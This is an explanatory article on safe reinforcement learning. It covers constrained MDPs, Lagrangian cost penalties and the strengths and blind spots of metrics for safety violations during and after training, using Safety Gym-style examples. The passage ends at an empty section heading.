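# Measuring safety violations and task performance in safe reinforcement learning, including under extreme conditions

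## What a safe reinforcement learning experiment measures

Safe reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that trains agents to do a task while keeping some measure of harm within a limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the controller of a robot, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Outside a simulator, its mistakes can cause real harm. A robot can injure someone while it learns to carry boxes, and a controller for a power grid can damage the grid. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a second signal that records harm, and an experiment measures both how well the agent did the task and how much harm it did.

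Harm is harder to report than task performance. An average can hide a few very harmful episodes, and a count that starts after training leaves out any harm done during training.

### A robot among hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of test environments meant to give the field a common benchmark. In one of them, a small simulated robot drives around a flat arena, using one actuator to turn and another to move forwards and backwards. The robot has to reach a goal, which jumps to a new random place each time the robot gets there. Circular hazards lie on the floor along the way. The robot can drive straight through them, and that is often the quickest route.

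An episode is one run of 1,000 steps, and the simulator shuffles the layout before each episode. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into an action. The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and more for arriving, and the sum over the episode is the return. The simulator also records a cost of 1 for every step the robot spends doing something unsafe and 0 for every other step, and the sum of these is the episodic cost. The cost limit, d, is the highest average episodic cost allowed. Ray and colleagues set it at 25, so the robot may spend an average of 25 of its 1,000 steps in hazards. The experimenter chooses this limit; it doesn't follow from the design of the arena. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a much faster benchmark that runs on graphics processors, uses the same limit and episode length for its own version of the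 task.

The standard formal statement of the robot's problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. A Markov decision process is a world in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The constrained version adds the cost and its limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big] \le d$$

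The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among all policies π whose expected episodic cost is at most d. "Expected" means averaged over layouts and any randomness in the policy, so a single episode with a cost of 200 does not violate the constraint as long as enough other episodes have low costs. Researchers can set stricter constraints, for instance on the probability of exceeding the limit or on every state separately, but most practical work bounds the expected episodic cost.

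A Lagrangian method solves this problem by charging the robot for cost. The charge per unit is a number called the multiplier, λ, and the robot learns from its reward minus λ times its cost. Nobody has to choose λ by hand, because the algorithm adjusts it as training goes on. In Ray and colleagues' experiments each round of learning with this robot used 30,000 steps, which makes thirty episodes. In the simplest form of the method, the algorithm averages the episodic cost over the round and updates the multiplier:

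$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\big)$$

Here Ĵ_c is the measured average cost and η is a step size. If the thirty episodes average 60, the multiplier rises, which increases the penalty for hazards, and later updates push the policy away from them. If they average 10, the multiplier falls, and the robot can take slightly more risk to reach more goals. The multiplier never drops below zero, since a negative one would reward the robot for staying in hazards.

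### Why reward and cost stay separate

Since the robot ends up learning from reward minus a penalty anyway, many engineers fix the penalty weight before training and do without the constraint. Ray and colleagues objected that no known rule turns a desired level of safety into the right weight, at least none that a designer could check before training. A designer who wants at most 25 steps in hazards has to choose a weight, such as 0.1, 1 or 10, train the robot, and count the steps. The robot learns to drive through hazards if the weight is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) adds that the right weight depends on how the world responds to the agent's actions, which the agent does not know when it starts.

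CRAX shows how much the effect of a fixed penalty weight can vary across tasks and difficulty levels. One of its baselines subtracts cost from reward with a fixed weight of 1.0. On the three difficulty levels of the robot's task, which differ in the number and kind of hazards and the size of the goals, this weight produced average costs of 10.2, 50.2 and 87.5, against a limit of 25 on every level. (Cost in this version can grow as the robot goes deeper into a hazard, so these are not counts of steps.) On the easiest level, the weight made the robot too cautious. It earned a return of 27.1, while a Lagrangian version of the same learning algorithm earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. On the easiest level of other tasks in the benchmark, the same weight gave a cost of 1.0 for a running humanoid and 150.8 for a robot that pushes a block. A designer could surely do better by tuning the weight for each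 task, but that requires repeated training, and on a real robot every run can do damage.

For some tasks, a learner can maximise the weighted sum perfectly and still fail the requirement, whatever the weights. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return. Choosing between the two options by a fair coin toss at every step solves the problem exactly. But the weighted sum is a single reward, and a problem with a single reward always has an optimal policy that uses neither chance nor memory, a standard result that the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works through in detail. Such a policy always takes the same exit from the base, so it never visits one of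 the regions.

The general claim against fixed penalty weights has a counterexample, for safety requirements stricter than the robot's. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies systems with deterministic dynamics that must never enter a set of failure states. It proves that some finite penalty always makes the optimal controller both safe and as good at the task as safety allows, and that any larger penalty also works. Choosing a large penalty is therefore a rule of sorts, but it is less helpful in practice because designers often cannot compute the minimum and a huge penalty can hinder exploration. The result still narrows the case against fixed weights, which is strongest for a limit like 25 that permits some cost but not much.

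Another objection is that, even with reward and cost separated, constrained reinforcement learning just moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting systems to act as their users intend, have long worried about rewards that look correct but produce bad behaviour. Somebody has to write the cost function too, and it can have the same flaw. Safety Gym illustrates this on a small scale. The easier version of the robot's arena contains a vase, which represents a fragile object, but the cost function ignores it, so a robot can knock the vase over and still have a perfect safety record if it avoids every hazard.

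Ray and colleagues reply to this critique that the two lines of work are compatible, because techniques that learn a reward from human data can learn a cost in the same way. They also conjecture, without testing it, that a separate list of "don'ts" would be easier to learn and would transfer better between tasks. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, whereas a cost for striking a human applies to both. The more modest claim, that the two are compatible, has held up. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers a cost from preferences and then trains a policy on it with a standard Lagrangian method. However, the multiplier still pushes down the inferred cost, including any errors in it. So the reply seems right about compatibility, but the objection still mostly applies to measurement, because a reported cost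 of 25 means 25 units of whatever the cost function counts.

### During training and after it

Ray and colleagues also objected that a fixed penalty, even one that yields a safe final policy, does not limit what happens during training. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) distinguishes between requiring the final policy to keep its expected cost within d and requiring every intermediate policy to do the same. Only the first requirement matters when a policy learns entirely in simulation, but both matter when a robot learns on real hardware. Ray and colleagues expected more training to move into the real world because good simulators of human behaviour are so hard to build.

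Lagrangian methods tend to do worse during training than after it because the multiplier accumulates past excess cost. Early on, the robot gets better at reaching goals, its cost rises, and the multiplier rises after a delay. The multiplier peaks when the cost has come back down to the limit of 25, so the cost keeps falling. Then the multiplier shrinks and the robot drifts back into the hazards. Stooke and colleagues recognised this as a familiar fault of controllers that react only to accumulated error, and they damped the swings by adding terms for the current excess and its rate of change. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, a high starting value for the multiplier makes early exploration safer but can interfere with the task, while a low one delays the search for safe policies. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement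 Learning* (2026) still treats the instability of a single multiplier as a widely recognised difficulty. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cautions against confusing a Lagrangian method with a safety filter, a separate component that checks each action and replaces it if it looks unsafe.

Safety during training can differ greatly from safety at the end of it. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods on the easiest level of a task where a humanoid must run without breaking a speed limit. All four met the cost limit at the end, but three had exceeded it during training, one by an average of more than the limit itself. A table of final results would not show these violations.

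Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, an agent that keeps updating its multiplier satisfies its constraints in the long run and comes close to the best achievable reward. This guarantee applies to the whole sequence of behaviour, with the multiplier still changing, and not to the policy in place when the experimenter stops the run, which is the one most experiments evaluate.

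Before 2019 researchers had no agreed way to report any of this. Some compared learning curves by eye and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit; others counted how often the agent entered an undesired state during training. Ray and colleagues recommended three quantities:

- the average return of the final policy;
- the average episodic cost of the final policy, which the experimenter compares with d;
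- the cost rate, meaning the average cost per step over the whole of training.

For the robot, a training run that just meets the limit on average has a cost rate of 25/1,000, or 0.025, which adds up to 250,000 units of cost over ten million training steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and the measure has not become standard in later work. Tomilin and colleagues first report the final return and cost, usually averaged over ten independently trained policies, and measure safety during training by counting only the cost above the limit.

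### What "extreme conditions" can mean

All three quantities describe nominal conditions, the distribution of situations on which the agent trained. Claims about safety under extreme conditions go beyond that, and "extreme conditions" has at least three meanings that require quite different experiments.

"Extreme conditions" can refer to rare, costly episodes under nominal conditions. The arena is unchanged, but the random layout happens to surround the goal with hazards. Suppose 24 episodes in 25 cost nothing and the remaining one costs 625. The average is 25, and the policy meets its limit. A constraint on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst stated fraction of episodes, would catch this, but the ordinary CMDP constraint does not. Because the distribution is fixed, such an episode has a definite probability, which an experimenter can estimate by running enough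 episodes.

"Extreme conditions" can also mean conditions outside the training distribution, such as a floor with less grip than any in training, or a failing sensor. Ray and colleagues called robustness to this kind of shift a key issue for safety, and they shuffled the layouts partly for that reason. But their training and evaluation layouts come from the same distribution, so a good score shows only that the robot can handle new arrangements of a familiar arena. They left harder transfers, such as moving a trained robot to an arena with far more hazards, to future work. The result of a test outside the training distribution depends on which change the experimenter chose, and usually nobody knows how likely that change is in the real world.

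The remaining meaning is a worst case that an adversary picks. The adversary is a person or a search algorithm that looks for the layout, push or false sensor reading that makes the policy being tested do the most harm. Safety Gym has no such adversary. Its "gremlins" are moving objects that the robot must dodge, but they don't target the policy's weak points. The worst case counts however rarely it would occur by chance. If a policy passes, a better search than the experimenter was able to run might still find a case where it fails.

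## What each violation metric counts and hides

Even under nominal conditions, a policy can exceed its cost limit slightly but often, or severely but rarely, and no single number shows both how often and by how much. Researchers use several violation metrics, and most correspond to different constraints a designer might want. A policy can therefore look safe on one metric and dangerous on another even when both measurements are accurate.

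### Metrics for a finished policy

Suppose an experimenter stops training, runs the policy for N episodes and records their episodic costs, C₁ to C_N. The mean episodic cost is

$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i$$

The mean cost per episode estimates the expected cost in the CMDP constraint, so it is the right metric for checking that constraint. It does not measure how the cost varies between episodes.

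The violation rate is the share of episodes that break the safety criterion. When the criterion is an episodic cost above d, the formula is

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{number of episodes with } C_i > d}{N}$$

The violation rate matches a chance constraint, P(C > d) ≤ δ, where the designer chooses the acceptable probability δ that the cost C exceeds the limit d. Costs of 26 and 600 count the same if both exceed the limit.

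Two other metrics measure the size of the excess. Write (x)₊ for the positive part of x, which equals x when x is above zero and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{violation magnitude} = \frac{\sum_i (C_i - d)_+}{\text{number of episodes with } C_i > d}, \qquad \text{largest violation} = \max_i\,(C_i - d)_+$$

The magnitude doesn't match any standard constraint on its own. A policy that exceeds the limit by 5 once in a million episodes has the same magnitude as one that exceeds it by 5 in every episode. Requiring the largest violation to be zero in every possible episode amounts to a chance constraint with δ = 0.

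Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, define CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, through the value at risk, VaR, which is the cost that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\,C \mid C \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\,\big]$$

CVaR_α is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, and it matches a tail constraint, CVaR_α ≤ d. A policy that satisfies this constraint also satisfies the expected-cost constraint with the same limit d, because the mean cost of the worst episodes is at least as high as the mean cost of all episodes. Its cost also exceeds d in at most a fraction α of episodes.

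An example with a cost limit of d = 25 shows how far these metrics can diverge. Over 100 episodes, policy A incurs zero cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Policy B incurs a cost of 30 in every episode.

| Metric | Policy A | Policy B | Matching constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episodic cost | 10 | 30 | Expected cost |
| Violation rate (cost above 25) | 10% | 100% | Chance |
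| Violation magnitude | 75 | 5 | None on its own |
| Largest violation | 75 | 5 | Cost limit in every episode |
| CVaR 0.1 | 100 | 30 | Tail |

Policy A easily satisfies the CMDP constraint, and policy B violates it. But B never exceeds the limit by more than 5, while one in ten of A's episodes has a cost of 100, four times the limit. Which policy is safer depends on what the cost represents. If it measures damage that accumulates, such as wear on a joint, A does a third as much damage as B. If a cost of 100 means the robot knocked someone over, most designers would probably choose B.

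Multiplying the violation rate by the magnitude gives the average excess over all episodes, which is 7.5 for A and 5 for B, so B still does better when frequency and size both count. A has the lower mean cost only because each of its 90 zero-cost episodes falls 25 units below the limit, and those unused units offset the excess from its high-cost episodes in the mean.

The ranking can also change with the CVaR level. At level 0.5, CVaR covers A's fifty worst episodes, ten of which cost 100 and forty nothing. Their average is 20, which is below both B's 30 and the limit d. A has the lower CVaR at any level above one third. The violation rate is similarly sensitive to the choice of d. If the designer raises d from 25 to 30, B's violation rate falls from 100% to zero, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

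The conditional-average formula for CVaR can give the wrong value when many episodes have the same cost, which is common because good policies have many episodes with zero cost. For policy A, the value at risk at level 0.1 is 0, because only a tenth of the episodes have a higher cost. The formula then averages every episode with a cost of at least 0, which includes all 100, and gives 10, the ordinary mean. Sorting the episodes by cost and averaging the worst ten gives the intended answer of 100.

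Small samples affect the metrics differently. An experimenter who runs policy A for only ten episodes has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no violation at all. CVaR 0.1 would then depend on a single episode. The largest violation can only rise as the experimenter runs more episodes, so comparing it between two policies makes sense only if both had the same number. Eckel and colleagues evaluated trained policies on 10 episodes in some tasks and 100 in others, and they reported CVaR at the less demanding level of 0.5. (Uneven costs like A's do occur: in one of their results the worst half of episodes averaged 85.2 and all episodes 42.6, so the better half cost nothing.)

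The mean episodic cost may differ from the quantity that guided training. Most benchmarks add up costs over a fixed-length episode. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, point out that deep safe reinforcement learning algorithms usually predict the effect of an update with a formula that assumes an endless episode and gives less weight to later costs. With a typical discount of 0.99 per step, a cost 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. In a simple test environment, the prediction error was larger than the change in cost itself. If the mismatch between the two definitions of cost caused a violation, the mean episodic cost would show the violation but not its cause.

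### Signed and unsigned violation

The unused cost in policy A's free episodes is an instance of a more general problem, which matters most during training. An epoch is one round of collecting data and updating the policy. Suppose the average episodic cost is 0 in one epoch and 50 in the next. With a limit of 25, the differences from the limit are −25 and +25, and they add up to zero. Adding only the positive part gives 25. If Ĵ_k is the average episodic cost in epoch k, the two sums over K epochs are

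$$\text{signed} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\hat{J}_k - d), \qquad \text{unsigned} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\hat{J}_k - d)_+$$

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) uses the terms "soft" and "hard" violation for this distinction. In its example, an agent's cost alternates between −1 and +1, and any cost above zero is a violation. After 100 episodes, the soft violation is 0 and the hard violation is 50, even though both describe the same run, in which half the episodes broke the constraint.

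The multiplier in a Lagrangian method depends on the signed sum. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, write it as its starting value plus the step size η times the sum of all past differences from the limit. Rearranged, and with the rule that the multiplier never drops below zero, this gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\hat{J}_k - d) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\eta K}$$

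where λ₀ and λ_K are the multiplier's values at the start and end. If the multiplier stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as training continues, so the average cost over the whole run ends up at or below the limit. Long-run guarantees like the one from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues typically rest on an argument of this kind. The inequality places no limit on the size of the swings. A run that alternates between 0 and 50 forever would satisfy it.

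Even when a metric takes positive parts, positive and negative differences can still cancel within whatever unit the experimenter averages over first. Suppose policy A runs an epoch of thirty episodes, in which three cost 100 each and the rest cost nothing, and the limit is 25. The epoch averages 10, so its excess over the limit is zero. If the experimenter takes the positive part for each episode before averaging, the average excess is 7.5. If no unsafe step is acceptable, all the cost counts as violation and the average violation is 10. Averaging first can never give a larger excess than taking the positive parts first. Two papers that report unsigned violation may not be comparable if one computes it per epoch and the other per episode or step.

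### What the theory guarantees

The strictest version takes the positive part at every single step. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, give each state s a cost c(s) and set a limit τ that applies to each step separately. Over K episodes of H steps, the violation is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(c(s_h^k) - \tau\big)_+$$

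where s_h^k is the state at step h of episode k. This matches an every-step constraint, under which the agent must never enter an unsafe state. They argue that the usual constraint on expected episodic cost is too weak for a robot that must not hit a wall, since many cheap steps can offset a dangerous one.

An agent that starts out with no knowledge of which states are unsafe can't avoid them all, so the theory bounds the total harm it does while it learns. The theory also bounds the regret, which is the total return that the agent gives up by not following the best safe policy from the start:

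$$\text{regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V^{*} - V^{\pi_k}\big)$$

Here V* is the expected return of the best safe policy, and V^{π_k} is the expected return of the policy in episode k. Regret is a signed sum. A policy that cuts through hazards may earn more than the best safe policy, which makes its term negative. Low regret alone is therefore not evidence of safety, and both papers also bound the unsigned violation.

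Wei and colleagues prove that, when the cost is a linear function of known features of the state and action, their algorithm's regret and hard violation both grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, K, apart from logarithmic factors. With m features, the violation bound is proportional to H√(mK). A hundredfold increase in episodes therefore raises the bound on total violation about tenfold and lowers the bound per episode to about a tenth, though the total can still grow without limit. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee slower growth with K on every problem of this kind.

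Xiong and colleagues obtain a similar result. With S states and T total steps, the violation grows roughly as √(ST), plus a term that depends on T only through logarithms. The regret also grows as √T, though the abstract and the theorem give different powers of the episode length in its bound. The violation result is stronger when every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least some fixed margin. The agent can then tell safe states from unsafe ones after a limited number of visits, and the total violation stops growing with T, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

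These guarantees rely on fairly strong assumptions. Wei and colleagues assume that transition probabilities and rewards are linear in the known features, and that every state has at least one safe action, although the agent doesn't know which one. Xiong and colleagues assume a finite number of states and a starting state from which some policy can avoid all unsafe states with certainty. They don't need a safe action in every state, so their setting allows dead ends, such as a robot moving too fast to stop before it reaches a hazard. Their algorithm works backwards from the states that seem unsafe, marking any earlier state in which every action might lead to one. A neural network that controls a robot from continuous sensor readings doesn't fit either set of assumptions, so neither bound applies to the benchmark results that most papers report.

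Both algorithms also reach their low totals by taking risks early. They treat an action as safe until experience suggests otherwise, so the agent discovers danger by running into it. Wei and colleagues defend this as "aggressive exploration" that makes the large majority of later episodes safer. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, their penalty for unsafe actions depends only on positive violations and never falls, so safe episodes can't reduce the penalty for later violations. Accepting early risk seems reasonable when early mistakes are tolerable, but a designer whose robot can't survive a single crash needs prior knowledge instead. Earlier methods that start with a known safe action in every state can, with high probability, stay safe throughout learning, but they also require a linear cost function.

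### Violations over the course of training

Deep reinforcement learning experiments can't fall back on such bounds, so they have to measure the violation during training. One metric for this is Ray and colleagues' cost rate:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{total steps during training}}$$

When episodes last 1,000 steps, the average signed violation equals the cost rate times 1,000, minus the cost limit of 25. Episodes above the limit therefore offset episodes below it, so a run with wide swings can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

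Tomilin and colleagues use excess cost integrated over training, which is the unsigned sum from the formula above with Ĵ_k taken epoch by epoch. With a limit of 25, a run that alternates between 0 and 50 averages 12.5 units of excess per epoch, and a run that stays at 25 has none. But the sum doesn't show how the violations are spread across epochs. Ten epochs at 5 over the limit and one epoch at 50 over both add 50.

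Some designers care most about how quickly an algorithm corrects itself. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, a paper on a Lagrangian method with an extra correction for violations, measure the time to safety. If the average cost first rises above the limit in epoch s and first comes back to it in epoch e, then

$$\text{time to safety} = e - s$$

They average this over all such excursions and all seeds. On three running tasks, their method averaged about 2 to 7 epochs. The average was higher where small policy changes had a large effect on cost, because the method takes more cautious steps there to avoid overshooting.

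Recovery time doesn't depend on how far the cost went above the limit. Averaging it can also make a worse run look better. A run with one excursion of twenty epochs has an average recovery time of 20, but adding ten excursions of one epoch each lowers the average to 2.7. An excursion that is still going on when training stops has no recovery time, and dropping it from the average would favour algorithms that never recover. Belouadah and colleagues partly deal with this by also reporting how often violations occur, and they measure how much return the agent keeps while it recovers.

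### The longest unsafe run

All the metrics so far treat 25 unsafe steps the same whether the agent takes them one at a time or all in a row. Eckel and colleagues argue that one long stay in an unsafe region is worse than many brief touches of its edge, because it does more harm and teaches the agent less about where the boundary is. They illustrate this with two paths that have similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with never more than three in a row.

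Their metric, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), starts from the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, m_τ, and divides it by the episode's length, l_τ. The agent collects a batch of episodes D between updates, and the highest value in the batch becomes the batch's score:

$$\mathrm{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}$$

EMCC is the average of these scores over many batches. Eckel and colleagues split training into thirds, so that later improvement can't offset dangerous early exploration, and average only the worst tenth of the batches within each third. EMCC doesn't match any of the standard constraints. An every-step constraint would force EMCC to zero, while a limit on EMCC would allow brief contact with a hazard but not long contact. Whether that is sensible depends on the harm. A motor that overheats can probably tolerate many short overloads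 better than one long one, but each collision with a person matters.

Tests of the metric used five algorithms and three seeds on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and Circle2D, a simple new environment. In Circle2D, a point moves in a plane for up to 50 steps. Its reward rises as it gets closer to the centre of a circular region, but each step that touches or enters the region usually incurs a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 5. The best safe position is at the end of a corridor on the far side of the circle.

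On the hardest of the four levels, two algorithms had the same cost rate, 0.11, but their runs of unsafe steps differed greatly in length. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to keep each update within the cost limit, while WCSAC is a Lagrangian method that constrains the CVaR of the cost instead of its mean. In the last third of training, CPO had an EMCC of 0.20 and WCSAC 0.50, so WCSAC's worst runs covered about half of an episode. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. After training, however, CPO's policy had a cost of 8.28 per episode, which is over the limit, and WCSAC's policy had almost none. An experimenter who evaluated only the final policies would have concluded that WCSAC was safer.

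EMCC can also make a consistently unsafe policy look good. On the three harder levels, a Lagrangian method based on the learning algorithm TRPO learned to ignore the constraint and go straight through the circle to the centre, yet it had the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms late in training. On one level, its final policy had a cost of 9 and an EMCC of 0.18, as nine consecutive unsafe steps out of fifty would give. The direct route crosses the circle quickly, so the unsafe run is short even though it happens every time. Eckel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reading EMCC together with the episodic cost. A low, stable EMCC with an episodic cost stuck above the limit suggests that the agent has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy.

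The difference in batch sizes is a more serious problem, at least for comparing algorithms. TRPO and CPO collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, while the other three algorithms, which reuse old data, collected one. The highest value among twenty episodes tends to be larger than the value for a single episode. Suppose one episode in a hundred contains an unsafe run that covers 80% of its length and the others contain none. About 18% of batches of twenty include such an episode, so the worst tenth of these batches all score 0.8. If each batch is a single episode, the worst tenth average only 0.08, so the same behaviour would produce an EMCC one tenth as large.

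This strengthens some of the results and weakens others. CPO scored lower than WCSAC despite its larger batches, so batch size is unlikely to explain the difference. On a Safety-Gymnasium task similar to Circle2D, the TRPO method had an EMCC of 0.77 in the middle third of training, while a Lagrangian method with single-episode batches had an EMCC of 0.26 but about twice the cost rate. Eckel and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the TRPO method explored more dangerously. But the TRPO method's batches contained twenty episodes, so some of the gap may come from batch size.

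Dividing by the episode's length is meant to account for episodes that end early. In a task where a one-legged robot must hop forward without exceeding a speed limit, a fall ends the episode, so an agent that falls quickly has little time to accumulate cost. Early in this task, TRPO had lower episodic costs than SAC-LB, a method that replaces the multiplier with a smooth barrier near the limit. But TRPO's episodes were also much shorter, and its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76. Again, the larger batches may account for part of the difference. Dividing by length can also give an episode with far more unsafe steps a lower score. Eight unsafe steps in a ten-step episode score 0.8, while 300 in a row out of 1,000 score only 0.3.

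### One name for several quantities

Two papers may use the same name for different metrics. The violation rate in the example with policies A and B is the share of episodes with a cost above d. Under an every-step constraint, the natural rate is the share of episodes with any unsafe step. Belouadah and colleagues report a "violation frequency", the share of training epochs whose average cost is above the limit. The next table applies these criteria to the two policies and to a policy C, whose cost is 10 in every episode, with thirty episodes per epoch.

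| Criterion for a violation | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode with cost above 25 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Episode with any unsafe step | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Epoch with average cost above 25 | about 0.8% | 100% | 0% |

Policy A's rate drops from 10% to about 0.8% because an epoch violates the limit only if at least eight of its thirty episodes have many unsafe steps, which rarely happens by chance. Policy C's rate is either 0% or 100%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, report a "constraint violation rate" for groups of agents that must avoid collisions at every moment. A limit of 25 unsafe steps would make no sense there, and their percentages can't be meaningfully compared with the share of epochs over such a limit.

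A violation count also depends on which part of training it covers. Belouadah and colleagues start counting after the first 30% of the training budget. In Eckel and colleagues' experiments, the algorithms that learn only from fresh data generally had their longest unsafe runs in the first third of training, so a count that starts later would miss much of their most dangerous behaviour. Dai and colleagues consider only the updates made in "safety-critical areas" and report the share that violated the constraint. Their own method violated it in 4% to 14% of these updates on four tasks. Two of the other methods have no figure for one task each. They made no updates in the critical area because they never found a good safe policy there, which is a worse result than a high violation ratio.

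A policy that satisfies its constraint can still have a high share of violating epochs. When reward and cost conflict, the best policy under a CMDP constraint usually has an expected cost exactly at the limit. Each epoch measures that cost with some noise, so roughly half of the epochs will exceed the limit even if the policy never changes. The violation rate can be the same for this harmless noise as for large swings in cost, so it helps to report the size of the violations too.

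Zhang and colleagues report both the violation rate and the violation magnitude, along with the average cost during training. Their method adjusts the multiplier using a technique from control engineering that estimates and cancels disturbances. They compared it with the damped multiplier from Stooke and colleagues on a task in which a simulated car pushes a box. With the learning algorithm DDPG, their method lowered the violation rate only from 52% to 47%, but it lowered the magnitude from 7.25 to 2.88. With PPO, another standard algorithm, the rate fell much more, from 62% to 42%, while the magnitude fell only from 12.4 to 11.7. Reporting only the rate would make the method look much better with PPO than with DDPG.

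"Magnitude" seems to have a different meaning here as well. It appears to be the average excess over the cost limit across all of training, with the safe parts counted as zero. With a standard multiplier and the algorithm TD3, the average cost was 43.4, the violation rate was 81%, and the reported magnitude was 20.7. If the limit was 25, the usual value in these benchmarks, the average cost was 18.4 above it. If the magnitude were the average excess among violations only, the average excess over all of training would be 0.81 × 20.7, or about 16.7, which is too small to account for the 18.4.

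If that reading is right, dividing the magnitude by the violation rate gives the average excess when a violation occurs. For PPO, this average rises from about 20 with the damped multiplier to about 28 with the new method. Violations would then be fewer but larger, although the results varied so much between seeds that this may be chance. For DDPG, the average falls from about 14 to 6.

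## Judging reward and violations together

Violation metrics alone aren't enough to compare two methods, because a robot that never moves scores almost perfectly on all of them. Experimenters therefore compare return and cost together. Some combine the two into one score, some rank only the policies that meet the cost limit, and some plot one against the other. These approaches can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

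### Penalised sums and ratios

Two of Tomilin and colleagues' policies for the hazard arena make a convenient test case. The policy trained with a fixed penalty had a return of 27.1 and a cost of 10.2, while the Lagrangian policy had a higher return (34.3) but also a higher cost (24.9).

A penalised sum subtracts cost from return at a fixed rate w:

$$\text{score} = R - wC$$

If the score is return minus w times cost, the bolder policy scores 31.8 and the cautious one 26.1 at w = 0.1, but at w = 1 the cautious policy leads by 16.9 to 9.4. The order changes at a weight of about 0.49, and above about 2.7 a robot that stands still and scores zero beats both. This score works best when the weight comes from outside the experiment. For example, if return is the value in euros of the goods a warehouse robot delivers, and cost is the damage it does in euros, then w is 1 and the score is the profit.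 Few benchmarks measure return and cost in the same unit, so an experimenter can often choose the winner by choosing w.

Dividing return by cost avoids having to choose a weight. The cautious policy scores 2.66 and the bolder one 1.38. A ratio makes sense when the amount of work is fixed in advance. A delivery company that has to drive a million kilometres can multiply collisions per kilometre by that distance to get total collisions. But when the amount of work isn't fixed, a robot that earns a return of 1 at a cost of 0.1 scores 10, far above both policies, despite doing almost nothing. The ratio also misranks policies when returns are negative. A return of −100 gives a ratio of −10 at a cost of 10 and −2 at a cost of 50, so the more harmful policy scores higher.

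### Passing or failing a cost limit

The rule closest to the CMDP discards every policy whose average cost exceeds the limit and ranks the rest by return. It needs no weight, and a policy gains nothing from being further below the limit. With a limit of 25, the bolder policy ranks first, but its average cost of 24.9 is only 0.1 below the limit. At 25.1 it would have been discarded and the cautious policy would have ranked first, although a difference of 0.2 is one unit of cost every five episodes.

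Evaluation noise is usually much larger than that. If the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 50, an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 5. A policy with a true average cost of 27 then meets a limit of 25 in about one evaluation out of three. An experimenter who evaluates ten such policies once each is almost certain to see at least one pass, and may report that policy as the best safe one. True averages this close to the limit are common, because the best CMDP policies usually have an average cost right at the limit.

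A set of runs can also have a lower average cost than another set but fewer runs that meet the cost limit. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained one method in two sets of runs on a simulated racing task, using the same five seeds and a limit of 25 for each set. The final training cost averaged 22.4 in one set, and four of the five runs met the limit. In the other set it averaged 20.1, but only three runs met the limit because two ended slightly above it, at 27.0 and 28.2.

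*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) objects to positive cost limits, such as 25, when any cost means catastrophe. It argues that such limits confuse the problem statement with an algorithm setting, but accepts them for things like wear or battery use. The objection seems right for collisions with people, but a pass mark of zero favours policies that do nothing even more than a positive one does.

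### Normalised return and cost

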